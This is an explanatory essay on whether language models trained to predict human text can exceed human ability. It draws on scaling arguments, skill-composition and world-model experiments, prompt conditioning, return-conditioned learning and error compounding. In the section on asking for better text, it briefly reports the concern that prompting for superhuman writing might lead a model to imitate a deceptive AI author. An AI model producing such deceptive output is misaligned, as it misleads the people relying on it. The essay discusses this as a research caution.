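Christiano illustrated the problem with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly means breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted message and chooses at random still wins a third of the time, which takes no exceptional intelligence. The difficulty of doing a task perfectly is therefore weak evidence about the ability of a system that performs far below that level.

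Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being human is not enough to solve the task GPT models face. He was answering people who think a model trained to imitate human text has no reason to learn anything humans can't do. He agreed that predicting text perfectly is not harder in principle than perfectly solving the tasks humans evolved to solve. Kulveit agreed that their argument is wrong, but still thought parts of the essay supported the conclusion poorly.

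Later reviewers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* were also divided. One accused Yudkowsky of claiming in the essay that the task is harder than being a human, but defending in the comments only the weaker claim that being a human isn't enough to solve it. Another thought Kulveit had misread an argument about incentives as one about the mathematics of two tasks. On this reading, the essay shows that when a model with roughly human abilities gets slightly better, its loss goes down on some text.

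### What the incentive leaves open

The narrower claim seems right to me as a matter of mathematics, and the list of primes is enough to establish it.

A purely predictive model need not stop at the human level just because people wrote its training data, though something may still limit such models in practice.

But the claim is weaker than it sounds, because it is true of almost any objective. In a reply that Yudkowsky affirmed as his intended reading, a commenter noted that it also applies to playing chess and calculating digits of pi. People don't do either perfectly, so there is no reason to expect a system trained on them to stop at human ability. That doesn't suggest that a program trained to calculate digits of pi will become good at medicine. Text is special because of the range of things it records, which is a property of the data rather than the objective.

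The size of the incentive also matters, because rare text barely affects the average loss. Suppose a training set of a trillion tokens contains a thousand lines from the list of primes. Learning to factor would save 500 bits on each line, or 500,000 bits in total, which would lower the average loss by 0.0000005 bits per token. A tiny improvement in predicting common words would lower it more. The loss does reward superhuman factoring, but only very slightly, and other improvements would reduce the loss much more easily.

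Kulveit's lottery example shows why even a strong incentive may achieve nothing. The prospect of winning leads some people to try to predict the numbers, but it doesn't make them able to. Sutskever later raised the possibility, in a 2025 interview with Patel, that models generalize inadequately, which would be a problem with the learner rather than the objective.

The loss also doesn't determine how a model does its most useful thinking. Christiano suggested comparing two ways to have a model predict the outcome of a news story. It can predict the outcome directly, or it can predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the second way gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning steps, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. If direct prediction is better, the model has learned something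 about news stories that people can't put into words. Christiano thought that each way was better in some respects, and that copying human steps was more useful for most economically relevant work. He expected the copying to stop mattering for a near-perfect predictor, but also expected AI to transform the world long before anyone built one.

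## How much of that knowledge training actually produces

Factoring is an extreme case, but learning an ordinary skill can also lower the loss very little. Suppose that keeping track of who owes whom money in a story matters on one token in 100,000, and that a model with this skill saves 3 bits each time. Learning it lowers the average loss by 0.00003 bits per token. Chinchilla's refitted reducible loss is about 0.16 nats (0.23 bits) per token, so the model could still lack more than 7,000 skills that each reduce the loss by this amount.

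The incentive is stronger than the sum makes it look. A trillion tokens of such text contain ten million places where the skill helps, and training adjusts the parameters after every batch, so it has many chances to build the skill. But researchers can't tell from the loss alone whether a model has the skill, because a difference of 0.00003 bits is too small to pick out from the effects of all the other differences between two models. They have to test what models can do and examine what happens inside them to find out whether a falling loss brings knowledge of the world or only better surface prediction.

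### The last small gains in loss

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, that the hardest abilities account for these small gains. An untrained model needs 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter occurs brings this down to about 5 bits, learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4, and learning which words go together brings it below 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense, and each further improvement is smaller and takes longer.

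Gwern gives the example of a sentence in which Janelle eats some ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things. A model that picks the pronoun at random has one bit of loss on that word. Averaged over the sentence's 70 or so characters, this is less than 0.02 bits per character, although any reader would notice the mistake. Calling someone dead ten sentences after describing them as alive adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Gwern compares this to human lives, in which people make millions of ordinary decisions equally well, but a single bad one can put someone in prison.

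Gwern put human loss at about 0.7 bits per character, over 0.4 bits below the models of the time, and treated the difference as everything that people understood and models didn't. The guessing experiments on web text contradict this part of the argument, since even small models predicted the text better than people did. The point about rare, difficult passages still holds, because it doesn't depend on how well people predict.

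As evidence that loss matters, Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, an ability GPT-2 had shown to a much smaller degree. He put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, roughly half. The first figure is in bits, but the second comes from a formula that appears to be in nats, and 1.73 nats is about 2.5 bits. The loss therefore fell by about a quarter. If anything, this makes the example stronger, because a smaller improvement in prediction came with the same change in ability.

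Gwern also explained why the argument had never fully convinced him. He worried that models might be too limited in size or design, that logical reasoning might affect text so little that learning it would take more text than exists, and that models might keep memorising facts without ever learning to reason. He thought GPT-3 had largely resolved these doubts, but one model's success can't show how much of the rare and difficult material it had learned.

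### Whether models learn rare skills

A more direct test is to put a rare skill into the training text and see which models learn it. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) did this in *Why Larger Models Learn More*. They trained models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, to which they added examples of two invented tasks. Each example is three tokens long. The first two tokens come from a set of 100, and the model has to predict the third. In one task, the 100 tokens have a hidden order, and the third token gives the result of comparing the first two. In the other, each of the 100 tokens stands for a number, and the third token gives the sum of the first two, wrapping back to zero like a clock.

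Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The models trained on half of them, so a model that only memorised its examples would fail on the rest. The researchers varied how often the examples appeared, from about a thousand per batch to one in every ten batches, or roughly one per 42 million tokens. A skill that matters on one token in 100,000 would come up about 42 times per batch, well within that range.

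Larger models learned rarer tasks and did better on pairs they had never seen. Models learned frequent tasks before rare ones. Addition was harder than comparison, and only the larger models with more frequent examples showed grokking, in which a model memorises its training examples and much later starts to get new ones right.

Huang and colleagues explain this with a simpler set-up of 32 artificial tasks that share one small network. Each task consists of patterns, and a pattern's value is the task's frequency times the pattern's importance within the task. A network with room for N patterns does best by keeping the N most valuable ones. Suppose one task makes up half the data, and a minor pattern accounts for 1% of that task. The pattern's value is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. Another task makes up 0.25% of the data, and its main pattern accounts for 60% of that task, so the pattern's value is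 only 0.0025 × 0.6 = 0.0015. A network with room for only one of these patterns keeps the minor pattern from the common task and fails the rare task, however long it trains.

The network also has to retain what it learns about a rare task between examples. In one experiment, the researchers withheld the rare task for 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied all the missing examples at once. Small networks learned something from each burst, but training on the common tasks erased it before the next one. Large networks retained enough to build on. The language models showed the same pattern, doing worse when the same number of examples came in fewer, larger bursts. Updates from ordinary text often disturbed the parameters that the comparison task relied on in the 20-million-parameter model, but left those parameters almost unchanged in the billion-parameter model.

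This answers one of Gwern's doubts, since a large enough model can learn even a very rare skill. It also supports the claim that a model's size limits what it learns in a way that more data can't fix. But the inserted tasks are far simpler than most of what people call reasoning, and Huang and colleagues didn't test models that were larger than 4 billion parameters or trained for unusually long. A thousand lines of factored primes in a trillion tokens would be about 24 times rarer than the rarest inserted task, and much harder to learn from. Huang and colleagues also point out that adding more examples of a skill may be more efficient than enlarging the model, in which case the developer's choice of text matters as much as the final loss.

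### Whether models converge

If the last gains in loss carry the hardest abilities, whoever can afford the most computing power should stay ahead. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, expect the opposite. They compare two developers who train on the same kind of text. One always spends $1,000 on a model, while the other starts with $1,000 and spends about 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which gives them 1.4 times as much computation per dollar every year, and from better algorithms, which are worth another factor of 2.8. The loss follows a version of the scaling law in which C is the number of operations used in training:

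L = 1.7 + 1070 / C^0.155

With these constants and a starting point of 10²⁰ operations, the reducible losses in nats per token develop as follows:

| Year | $1,000 model | Leading model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 52 |

The difference peaks after a little more than three years and then shrinks towards zero, because both models approach the same floor. Gundlach and colleagues explain that predicting human text requires a limited number of abilities, and that larger models have only increasingly narrow and rare ones left to learn. If they are right, human text does limit what models can learn from prediction, and cheap models will eventually get close to that limit too.

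But the ratio in the last column keeps growing. After twenty years, the small model has about 50 times as much left to learn as the leading one. So whether the two have converged depends on whether ability follows the difference in loss or the ratio. Small differences can matter a great deal in a task with many steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so 90% of the time.

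Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons to think that the difference matters most. One is that scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, follow an S-shaped curve as the loss falls, so two good models end up with nearly the same score. This is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, scores converge near the top of any exam that has a maximum score. They also calculate how much ordinary text an ideal judge would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. With the numbers in the table, the judge would need about 13 tokens in year 3 and about 220 in year 20. They note that specialised text would reveal the difference sooner, as one would expect if the remaining differences are concentrated in rare skills.

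Their market data are mixed too. On a harder version of the exam, the gap between the best model and the best one priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had narrowed. When they used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training budget, the result was inconclusive, and the gap may even have been growing.

They also describe three situations in which their conclusion might fail. The first is training on something other than a fixed body of human text, such as reinforcement learning or text that models generate, where the model may learn new kinds of skills and far exceed people. The second is when a tiny difference in average loss hides a large difference in ability. Their example is elementary arithmetic, which matters on few tokens but requires the model to learn the actual rules. The third is competition, where an opponent can deliberately look for situations the other model handles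 badly, and a slight advantage can win most games.

Accepting the second exception means accepting most of Gwern's argument. The remaining claim is about average performance on ordinary text, where convergence seems likely. It leaves open whether a model with a lower loss can do something difficult that a cheaper one can't.

### Combining skills

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a reason to think the ratio matters. It begins with a well-known test sentence in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. People are certain that "they" means the councilmen. A model that assigns equal probability to both groups has a loss of one bit on the question of who feared violence, and all of that loss is reducible. Misunderstandings like this make up part of the reducible loss, which falls by nearly half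 when the model and its training data both grow tenfold. The total loss barely changes, because most of it is the entropy of the text.

In their theory, text consists of many short passages, and understanding each one requires several skills drawn at random from a long list. They assume that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood a passage, and that the model's average loss on these questions closely tracks its reducible loss. Because the skills are mixed at random, the model's errors can't all be concentrated in the same large group of skills. A model that gets few passages wrong must therefore be fairly good at most skills.

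The argument extends from single skills to combinations of skills by grouping passages. Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of passages, and after a tenfold increase in scale it misunderstands only 5%. If the passages are joined in pairs, at most 10% of the pairs contain a misunderstood passage. That matches the smaller model's error rate on single passages, but each pair requires twice as many skills. The argument therefore guarantees the larger model the same competence at pairs of skills that it guaranteed the smaller model at single skills. Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four skills, and a third to groups of eight.

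There soon isn't enough text to contain all these combinations of skills. Arora and Goyal imagine a model that is good at 10,000 individual skills after training on ten billion tokens. Their theory predicts that a thousandfold increase, to ten trillion tokens, would make it competent at most groups of eight skills. There are about 10³² such groups and only 10¹³ tokens, so the training text could include only a tiny fraction of them.

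In the table above, the leading model after ten years has a seventh of the small model's reducible loss. By Arora and Goyal's reasoning, it would be about as good at combinations of seven skills as the small model is at single skills, although their losses differ by less than a tenth of a nat. The theory assumes a great deal, including that skills mix at random and that the scaling law continues to hold. It covers only passages like those in the training data, and it allows for a model failing completely at some skills and combinations. It also doesn't explain how a network combines skills.

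Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Mix*, turned the idea into a test. They collected 101 language skills that Wikipedia describes, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. The test picks k skills and one topic at random and asks a model for a few sentences on the topic that show all the skills. GPT-4 did the grading, and the researchers checked samples themselves. A stricter version left out the most common skills and gave no credit for a skill whose name appeared in the answer. The scores below are the share of combinations for which the best of three attempts got full marks:

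| Skills to combine | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | 94% | 95% |
| 3 | 20% | 68% | 66% |
| 4 | 8% | 52% | 48% |
| 5 | 4% | 36% | 12% |
| 6 | not tested | 29% | 8% |

To check whether GPT-4 could have copied these combinations, Yu and colleagues estimated how often they occur in a large public collection of training text. A sentence shows a given skill at most 1.44% of the time and mentions a given topic at most 0.22% of the time, and there are up to 50 billion sentences. The expected number of passages with five particular skills and one particular topic is then at most:

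0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07

So even if GPT-4 reproduced every combination it had seen, copying would explain a success rate of only about 7%. It scored 12% on the strict version, so over a third of its successes must be new combinations. With six skills, copying would explain a success rate of at most 0.1%, and GPT-4 scored 8%.

The calculation assumes that skills occur independently of each other, which the researchers could check only for pairs. They also didn't know what GPT-4 was trained on. If its training text was ten times larger than the public collection, copying could explain all of the five-skill results but only about 1% of the six-skill results, so the six-skill results are more convincing. All the models tested had also undergone instruction tuning, so their scores don't isolate what next-token prediction contributed.

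In a follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a smaller model, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, on about 14,000 short texts written by GPT-4. Each text showed one, two or three skills, and those that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The model's success rate on combinations of three skills from other categories, such as logic and physical knowledge, rose from 4% to 37%. Fine-tuning on single skills raised it only to 5%, so the improvement came from practice in combining skills. With five skills, the model still succeeded only 2% of the time.

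Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a general ability to combine skills. The experiment also shows how much ability a little extra training can bring out in a model. Neither experiment requires knowledge beyond what all the authors have together, since Wikipedia explains every skill. But few individual authors could work any five of the skills into four sentences about sewing, and the *Skill-Mix* researchers took more than seven minutes on average to produce an answer with four.

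### Looking for a world model

A model could combine metaphor and logic skilfully without having an accurate picture of what it is writing about. Researchers test whether next-token training produces such a picture by using small worlds whose state and rules they know exactly. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs by turning them over. The lists never showed the board. The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict what was on each square from the network's internal activations, and the probes reconstructed the board with high accuracy.

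A powerful enough probe might work out the board itself from traces of the moves, so its success would be weaker evidence that the network had done so. This was a serious concern because Li and colleagues had good results only with nonlinear probes. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that much simpler linear probes also worked when trained to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. The network had therefore represented the board in a form simple enough for a linear probe to read.

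Because probing shows only that the information is present, Li and colleagues also altered the network's activations so that the probe would decode a different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, which is much better evidence that it uses the board to choose moves. Adam Karvonen found something similar in 2024 with a model trained on chess games written as text. Linear probes recovered the pieces on the board and an estimate of the players' strength, and changing these representations changed the model's play. The estimate of strength fits the argument from incentives, because a strong player and a weak one will play differently from the same position.

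Othello and chess are favourable cases, though, because a compact board determines which moves are legal and the training games explore the rules very thoroughly. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a model trained on directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan. It almost always proposed legal turns. But a model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same corner and have the same destination, and this model often didn't. The map the researchers reconstructed from its routes included streets that don't exist, and forcing the model to take detours made its navigation much worse. It had low loss on ordinary journeys because they seldom exposed the errors in its map.

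### Orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether a network has a world model by giving it a small amount of information about a new task and observing how it extrapolates, rather than by searching the network for a known state. The paper calls this an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several.

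The test case comes from the history of physics. Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with a force that depends on the masses of the two bodies and the distance between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, and r is the distance, so doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. A model trained on planetary orbits predicted them very accurately. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, it should also have learned easily to predict the forces, but it did not. When the researchers applied symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the model's force predictions, they got a nonsensical law.

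Someone can predict an orbit without knowing about forces, because once part of an ellipse is visible, geometry gives the rest. The training task rewarded accurate positions, which the model could predict without Newton's law. The failure to learn that law becomes a problem when the task changes. According to the paper, models that did better on inductive bias probes also did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depend on the same underlying world.

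A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), examines whether the objective or the learner causes the failure, and its results suggest it is the learner. Transformers don't learn the Newtonian model by default, but a few simple, general assumptions are enough to make them learn it. These assumptions, which include spatial smoothness, temporal continuity and temporal locality, each contain little information about gravity.

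Spatial smoothness means treating nearby positions as similar. A network that receives positions as tokens has to learn this, because it starts out with no indication that token 500 stands for a place right next to token 501. The original model's internal representations of positions poorly reflected where those positions were, even though the model was comparable to GPT-2 in size, data and training compute.

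Temporal locality means that the next position depends on the recent past. In Newton's mechanics, the current positions and velocities are enough to predict what comes next, and two successive positions give an approximate velocity. An ellipse is easier to find from a longer stretch of the path. This may be why the paper finds that context length controls which world model the transformer learns. More context can't make an ideal predictor worse, but it can let a real model predict well without learning the underlying law.

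Together, the two papers are strong evidence against a simple version of the incentive argument, that accurate prediction guarantees a model has found the process behind the data. Several different internal models can predict the same data almost equally well, and the learner's design affects which of them training produces. Changing the learner changed the result, so the papers are not evidence of a fixed cap. It is unclear how the remedy would carry over to language. The researchers knew they were looking for Newton's law and could choose assumptions that suit physical motion, but nobody has a comparable set of assumptions for everything people write about.

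The variety of text could also help. A model trained only on orbits can predict them without using forces, but a model trained on the web also has to predict physics textbooks, where Newton's law is stated explicitly. It would then learn the law from human writers, and researchers would have to test separately whether it uses the law to predict orbits.

### What low loss without a world model would look like

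The experiments use three kinds of evidence. Decoding a state from a network's activations shows that the information is present. If changing the representation changes the predictions accordingly, the network uses that information. Fine-tuning on a related task tests whether what the network learned carries over to questions it didn't train on. The orbit model failed this third kind of test. A model could pass the first two and still fail the third, because a representation that supports one kind of prediction can be useless for another.

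Negative results can also mislead. A probe can fail because researchers defined the state in the wrong terms, as happened with the first linear probes for Othello. The orbit model failed to extrapolate Newton's forces, but it may still have learned a world model closer to Kepler's ellipses. Anyone who claims that a model lacks a world model should therefore specify which world model they mean and how the model would behave differently if it had that one.

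To show convincingly that a language model had learned to predict text without learning what the text describes, researchers would start with a model whose loss is close to the best achievable on some kind of text, such as stories in which people move objects between rooms. They would then need to find three kinds of failure in the same model. It would treat two stories differently even though both leave every object in the same place, or lose track when a story takes an unusual but clear turn. Its answers would stay the same when researchers edited whatever the probes identify as an object's location. Fine-tuning it to answer a new question, such as which room is now the fullest, would take as many examples as fine-tuning a model that had never seen the stories. If larger models kept failing in these ways as their loss fell, more training of the same kind would be unlikely to teach them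 what the text describes.

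## Why imitation might stop at the human level

Some researchers think that even if a model learned everything its training text implies about the world, its output would still be about as good as human work, because it would use that knowledge to imitate people. Their reasons concern how software samples text from a model, what users can ask for in a prompt, how errors build up over long tasks, and whether a system can learn to do better without seeing the results of its actions.

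### Sampling from a perfect predictor

If software samples at a temperature of 1 from a model whose loss equals the entropy of the text, each possible answer x comes up as often as people would give it. The average score S on any test is then the same for the model as for the people:

Σ q(x) S(x) = Σ p(x) S(x)

In the earlier example where 70% of people correctly write "yes", the model gets about 14 out of 20 such questions right, even if it contains everything needed to answer all 20.

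A version of this holds for models that are nearly perfect. If scores run from 0 to 1, then by Pinsker's inequality the average scores of the model and the people differ by at most √(D/2), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence for the whole answer in nats. The divergence adds up over tokens, so a model with a reducible loss of 0.0002 nats per token has D = 0.02 for a typical 100-token answer, and its average score is within 0.1 of the human average. For Chinchilla, with about 0.16 nats per token, D is 16 and the limit is 2.8, which is more than the whole scale. For answers of this length, the reducible loss would have to fall below 0.02 nats per token before the limit was less than the whole scale.

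The argument is valid, but it limits capability less than it seems to. One reason is that p describes whoever writes in a given context. People who write about contract law are mostly lawyers, and people who annotate chess endings mostly play chess. On the three-part exam from earlier, a model that sampled from the right experts in each part could pass all three, which no single author could do. Plain sampling can therefore make a model competent in more subjects than any one person, but within each subject it keeps the model at the average of the relevant writers.

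A more serious gap is that people often find something out before they write it down. A predictor with a better theory than the chemist's would write her yield correctly one time in eight, while she could have guessed it only one time in 41 before measuring it. On the page of products and their prime factors, a perfect predictor would write the correct factors every time. The sampling argument limits the model to the quality of human text, which is higher than what people can do unaided whenever the text contains results that they measured, looked up or had a computer calculate.

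The argument that imitation stops at the human level is strongest for a base model sampled at a temperature of 1, on questions that people answer without outside help. If such a model regularly did better than the people who write in that context, it would be predicting them badly, and its loss on that kind of text could be lower. But models don't have to be sampled at that temperature, and lowering it can make correct answers more frequent.

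### Asking for better text

A user who wants better-than-average work can include text in the prompt that usually comes before excellent work. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) treats the prompt as an observation, from which the model infers what sort of world would contain a document that starts this way and predicts how the document continues.

Researchers prompted a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". (Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend.) The model wrote that there was no single solution. This was a sensible prediction, since a document with that title probably wouldn't contain one. When the researchers used the title of a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote that it had a full solution and began to outline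 it. The prompt changed how hard the model appeared to try, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this was the best it could do.

The approach becomes less reliable when a prompt asks for text that people are very unlikely to have written. A definitive textbook on an unsolved problem could be real, but it could also be an April Fools' joke or part of a story, and the model's prediction depends on how likely each explanation is. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model able to do a task at a superhuman level may still not show it if nobody alive could plausibly have produced the text the prompt describes. Dating the document in the future might help, since future researchers will know more. But their best guess was that the models of the time treated such a document as present-day writing that claims to come from the future. Training on text labelled with its true date and web address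 could make a future date more convincing.

Once AI systems write much of the internet, the most likely author of an outstanding text may be an AI. An exceptionally strong chess game must have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a program. This can be true even if AIs produce only a small share of the work. Suppose programs play 1% of recorded games, nearly all of them at some very high standard that people reach in only one game in a million. A game of that standard is then about 10,000 times as likely to come from a program as from people.

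This weakens the case for a ceiling at the human level, because a model that predicts an AI author no longer has to write like a person. But its output is only its prediction of what a superhuman author would write, and a model that plays poor chess won't play well just because the prompt mentions a grandmaster or a chess program. Hubinger and colleagues note that asking for more than a model can do gains nothing and adds risk, because the imagined author might be a deceptive AI, and even a rough prediction of its writing could be harmful. They therefore suggest trying increasingly ambitious prompts and stopping when the results no longer improve. They think this sort of prompting can at best safely reach what some conceivable person or group could produce. This is a limit on safe use, and a model's ability may exceed it.

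### What a request for success can achieve

A branch of reinforcement learning research studies requests like these in settings simple enough for proofs. In return-conditioned supervised learning, a model trains on records of past attempts at a task, each labelled with its return, the total reward that the attempt earned. The model learns to predict the next action from the situation and the return. The user then asks for a high return and has the model act out its prediction. With unlimited data, the result is:

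P(action | situation, return) = P(action | situation) × P(return | situation, action) / P(return | situation)

The model starts with how often people choose each action and adjusts that frequency for how often the action led to the requested return. This is the same calculation that earlier raised the probability of the risky chess move from 20% to 31%.

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) shows that asking a model for a high return can backfire when returns depend on luck. Suppose one option always gives a return of 0.9, and another gives 1 with a probability of 10% and otherwise 0. If the user asks for a return of 1, the model always chooses the second option, because only that option has ever produced a 1. It then averages 0.1, when it could have had 0.9 every time.

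Asking for a different return would solve that problem, but it doesn't always help. Suppose a good treatment works 90% of the time and doctors choose it in 10% of cases, while a bad treatment works 10% of the time and doctors choose it in the other 90%. Each treatment then accounts for half of the successes (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). A model asked for a success picks each treatment half the time and succeeds in 50% of cases. This is much better than the doctors' 18%, but someone who compared the two success rates would choose the good treatment every time and succeed in 90%.

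Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove that if actions have predictable results and the best possible return occurs in the data, asking for that return produces the best possible behaviour. But the best return may occur too rarely to learn from. In one of their examples, people choose between two roads and collect points until their first failure. Each success is worth one point on the good road, where people succeed 10% of the time, and half a point on the bad road, where they succeed 50% of the time. A total of three points is about 16 times as likely on the bad road, so asking for three points leads the model to the bad road. Only totals above half the number of steps must come from the good road, and in a task with 20 steps, at most one attempt in ten billion reaches such a total.

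Methods that compare individual steps avoid this problem because they need examples of each step, but not of a complete successful attempt. They can also combine the best parts of different attempts, which researchers call stitching. If one hiker knows the fastest way from the village to the bridge, and another knows the fastest way from the bridge to the summit, a learner that stitches can be faster than both. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that return-conditioned learning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data.

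Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, give an example in which three recorded attempts earn returns of 80, 81 and 75. A model asked for 81 repeats the second attempt, although it could have earned more by switching actions after the first step. They instead ask the model at each step for the highest remaining return that the data contain from the current situation. They prove that this does at least as well as the ordinary method, and it did better in simulated navigation and movement tasks. The model still uses only recorded steps, but it can combine them in a way that nobody has tried.

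In these results, the ordinary method can at most match the best recorded attempt, which can be far better than the average author's. The results also suggest that the method should work better for some kinds of text than others. Luck plays little part in producing a valid proof, so asking for one should favour good mathematics, whereas asking for the diary of an investor who made a fortune in a month may mostly favour people who took wild risks. Language models don't fit the theory exactly, since they train on many kinds of text at once and can learn about excellent attempts from mediocre ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues expect some learning of this kind when a model is simple and structured enough.

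### Errors that build up

Even if a model writes each sentence as well as an expert, it may go wrong over a long task. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, put this as a formula in talks in 2023. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, then an answer of n tokens is correct with this probability:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and a 1,000-token answer is almost always wrong. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the probability for 1,000 tokens to about 37%, but a 10,000-token answer is still almost always wrong. LeCun concluded that models that generate one token at a time can't be fixed without a major redesign.

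The mechanism is plausible because a model trains on text written by people but then has to continue text it wrote itself. Suppose it is annotating a chess game and writes that White has lost the queen, when the queen is still on the board. Chess books rarely contain this kind of mistake, so the model has had little practice recovering from it. It may treat the false statement as true and choose its next moves accordingly, which takes it further from its training data.

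Robotics researchers had studied the same problem under the name behaviour cloning, in which a system learns to predict what an expert would do in each situation. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the harm from errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a cloned driver has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and the first mistake puts the car in a ditch, so it loses all the remaining steps. Over 100 steps it loses about 5 on average. Over 200 steps it loses about 19, nearly four times as many, because there are twice as many chances to crash and each crash loses about twice as many steps. If the driver could get back on the road after one step, it would lose only about 0.1 steps over 100 and 0.2 over 200.

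LeCun's formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that no error can be corrected. The third assumption matters most. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 95% of its mistakes. The rate of lasting errors is then 0.05%, and the model completes 100 steps correctly 95% of the time and 1,000 steps 61% of the time. Human writing contains some examples of such correction, including errata, revised drafts and arguments in which the writer changes their mind. The formula also treats an error at any token as equally harmful, although many tokens in an answer could be different without making it wrong.

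In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) question whether a clone's error must grow with the square of the attempt's length. They analyse cloning with the logarithmic loss, the loss that language models train on, and measure the probability that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt. The clone and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, so it makes no difference whether disagreements are measured along the expert's path or the clone's, and the error isn't multiplied again when the clone acts for itself.

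Suppose a task becomes ten times as long and offers ten times as much total reward. Under the older analysis, the clone could need a hundred times as many demonstrations to stay within a fixed amount of the expert's reward. Under the newer one, it needs ten times as many, or no more than before if only the length increases. The newer result holds if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the clone uses the same network at every step, as a transformer does, and some setting of the network's weights would reproduce the expert exactly.

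Human writers don't meet the first condition, since two people (or the same person on two days) will continue a text differently. Foster and colleagues prove that with such experts, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with the square of the length, even if the expert can correct the clone. The number grows more slowly if no single choice changes the final result much. That may be true when choosing between two phrases, but not when choosing the wrong first step in a proof.

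Their experiments also gave mixed results. Clones of a simulated walking figure and of an Atari player did no worse relative to the expert when the researchers lengthened the task from 50 to 500 steps. In the experiment closest to language, small transformers copied another transformer that completed sequences of brackets, and they fell further behind it as the sequences got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming more complex with length, which made the expert harder to represent. These results concern how closely a clone can match its expert. They remove one reason to expect a clone to fall short, but they don't provide a reason to expect it to surpass the expert.

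Evidence from current models counts heavily against the claim that errors must ruin long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Its estimate for GPT-4, released in March 2023, is about 3.5 minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring beyond 16 hours. If each model made errors at a constant rate within a task, GPT-4's rate would be at least 270 times the later model's. The comparison shows that systems built around a language model can complete far longer tasks than they could in 2023, but it doesn't show what imitation alone can do, because the later model has had a great deal of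 reinforcement learning.

LeCun left Meta to start a company that develops world models. According to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), he still doesn't think large language models are a viable path to human-level intelligence.

### Learning from consequences

Sutton's objection would apply even if a model never made a mistake. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say, when what matters is what will happen. In his view, the model has no goal in the world, so it gets no feedback on whether what it said was right. Patel suggested that imitation could still be a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton disagreed because he thought that prior knowledge has to be about something, and that without a goal there is no standard for judging whether it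 is correct.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, his essay with Silver, makes the point with a historical example. A system that imitated human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, one from 1,000 years ago by God, and one from 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. Each advance required people to make predictions, test them and see them fail. Silver and Sutton extend the objection to reinforcement learning in which people judge a model's proposals before anyone acts on them. A rater who doesn't recognise a good idea will give it a low score, so the model can't discover strategies that its raters undervalue. Silver and Sutton want the reward to come from what happens afterwards, such as whether the people who eat a cake enjoy it.

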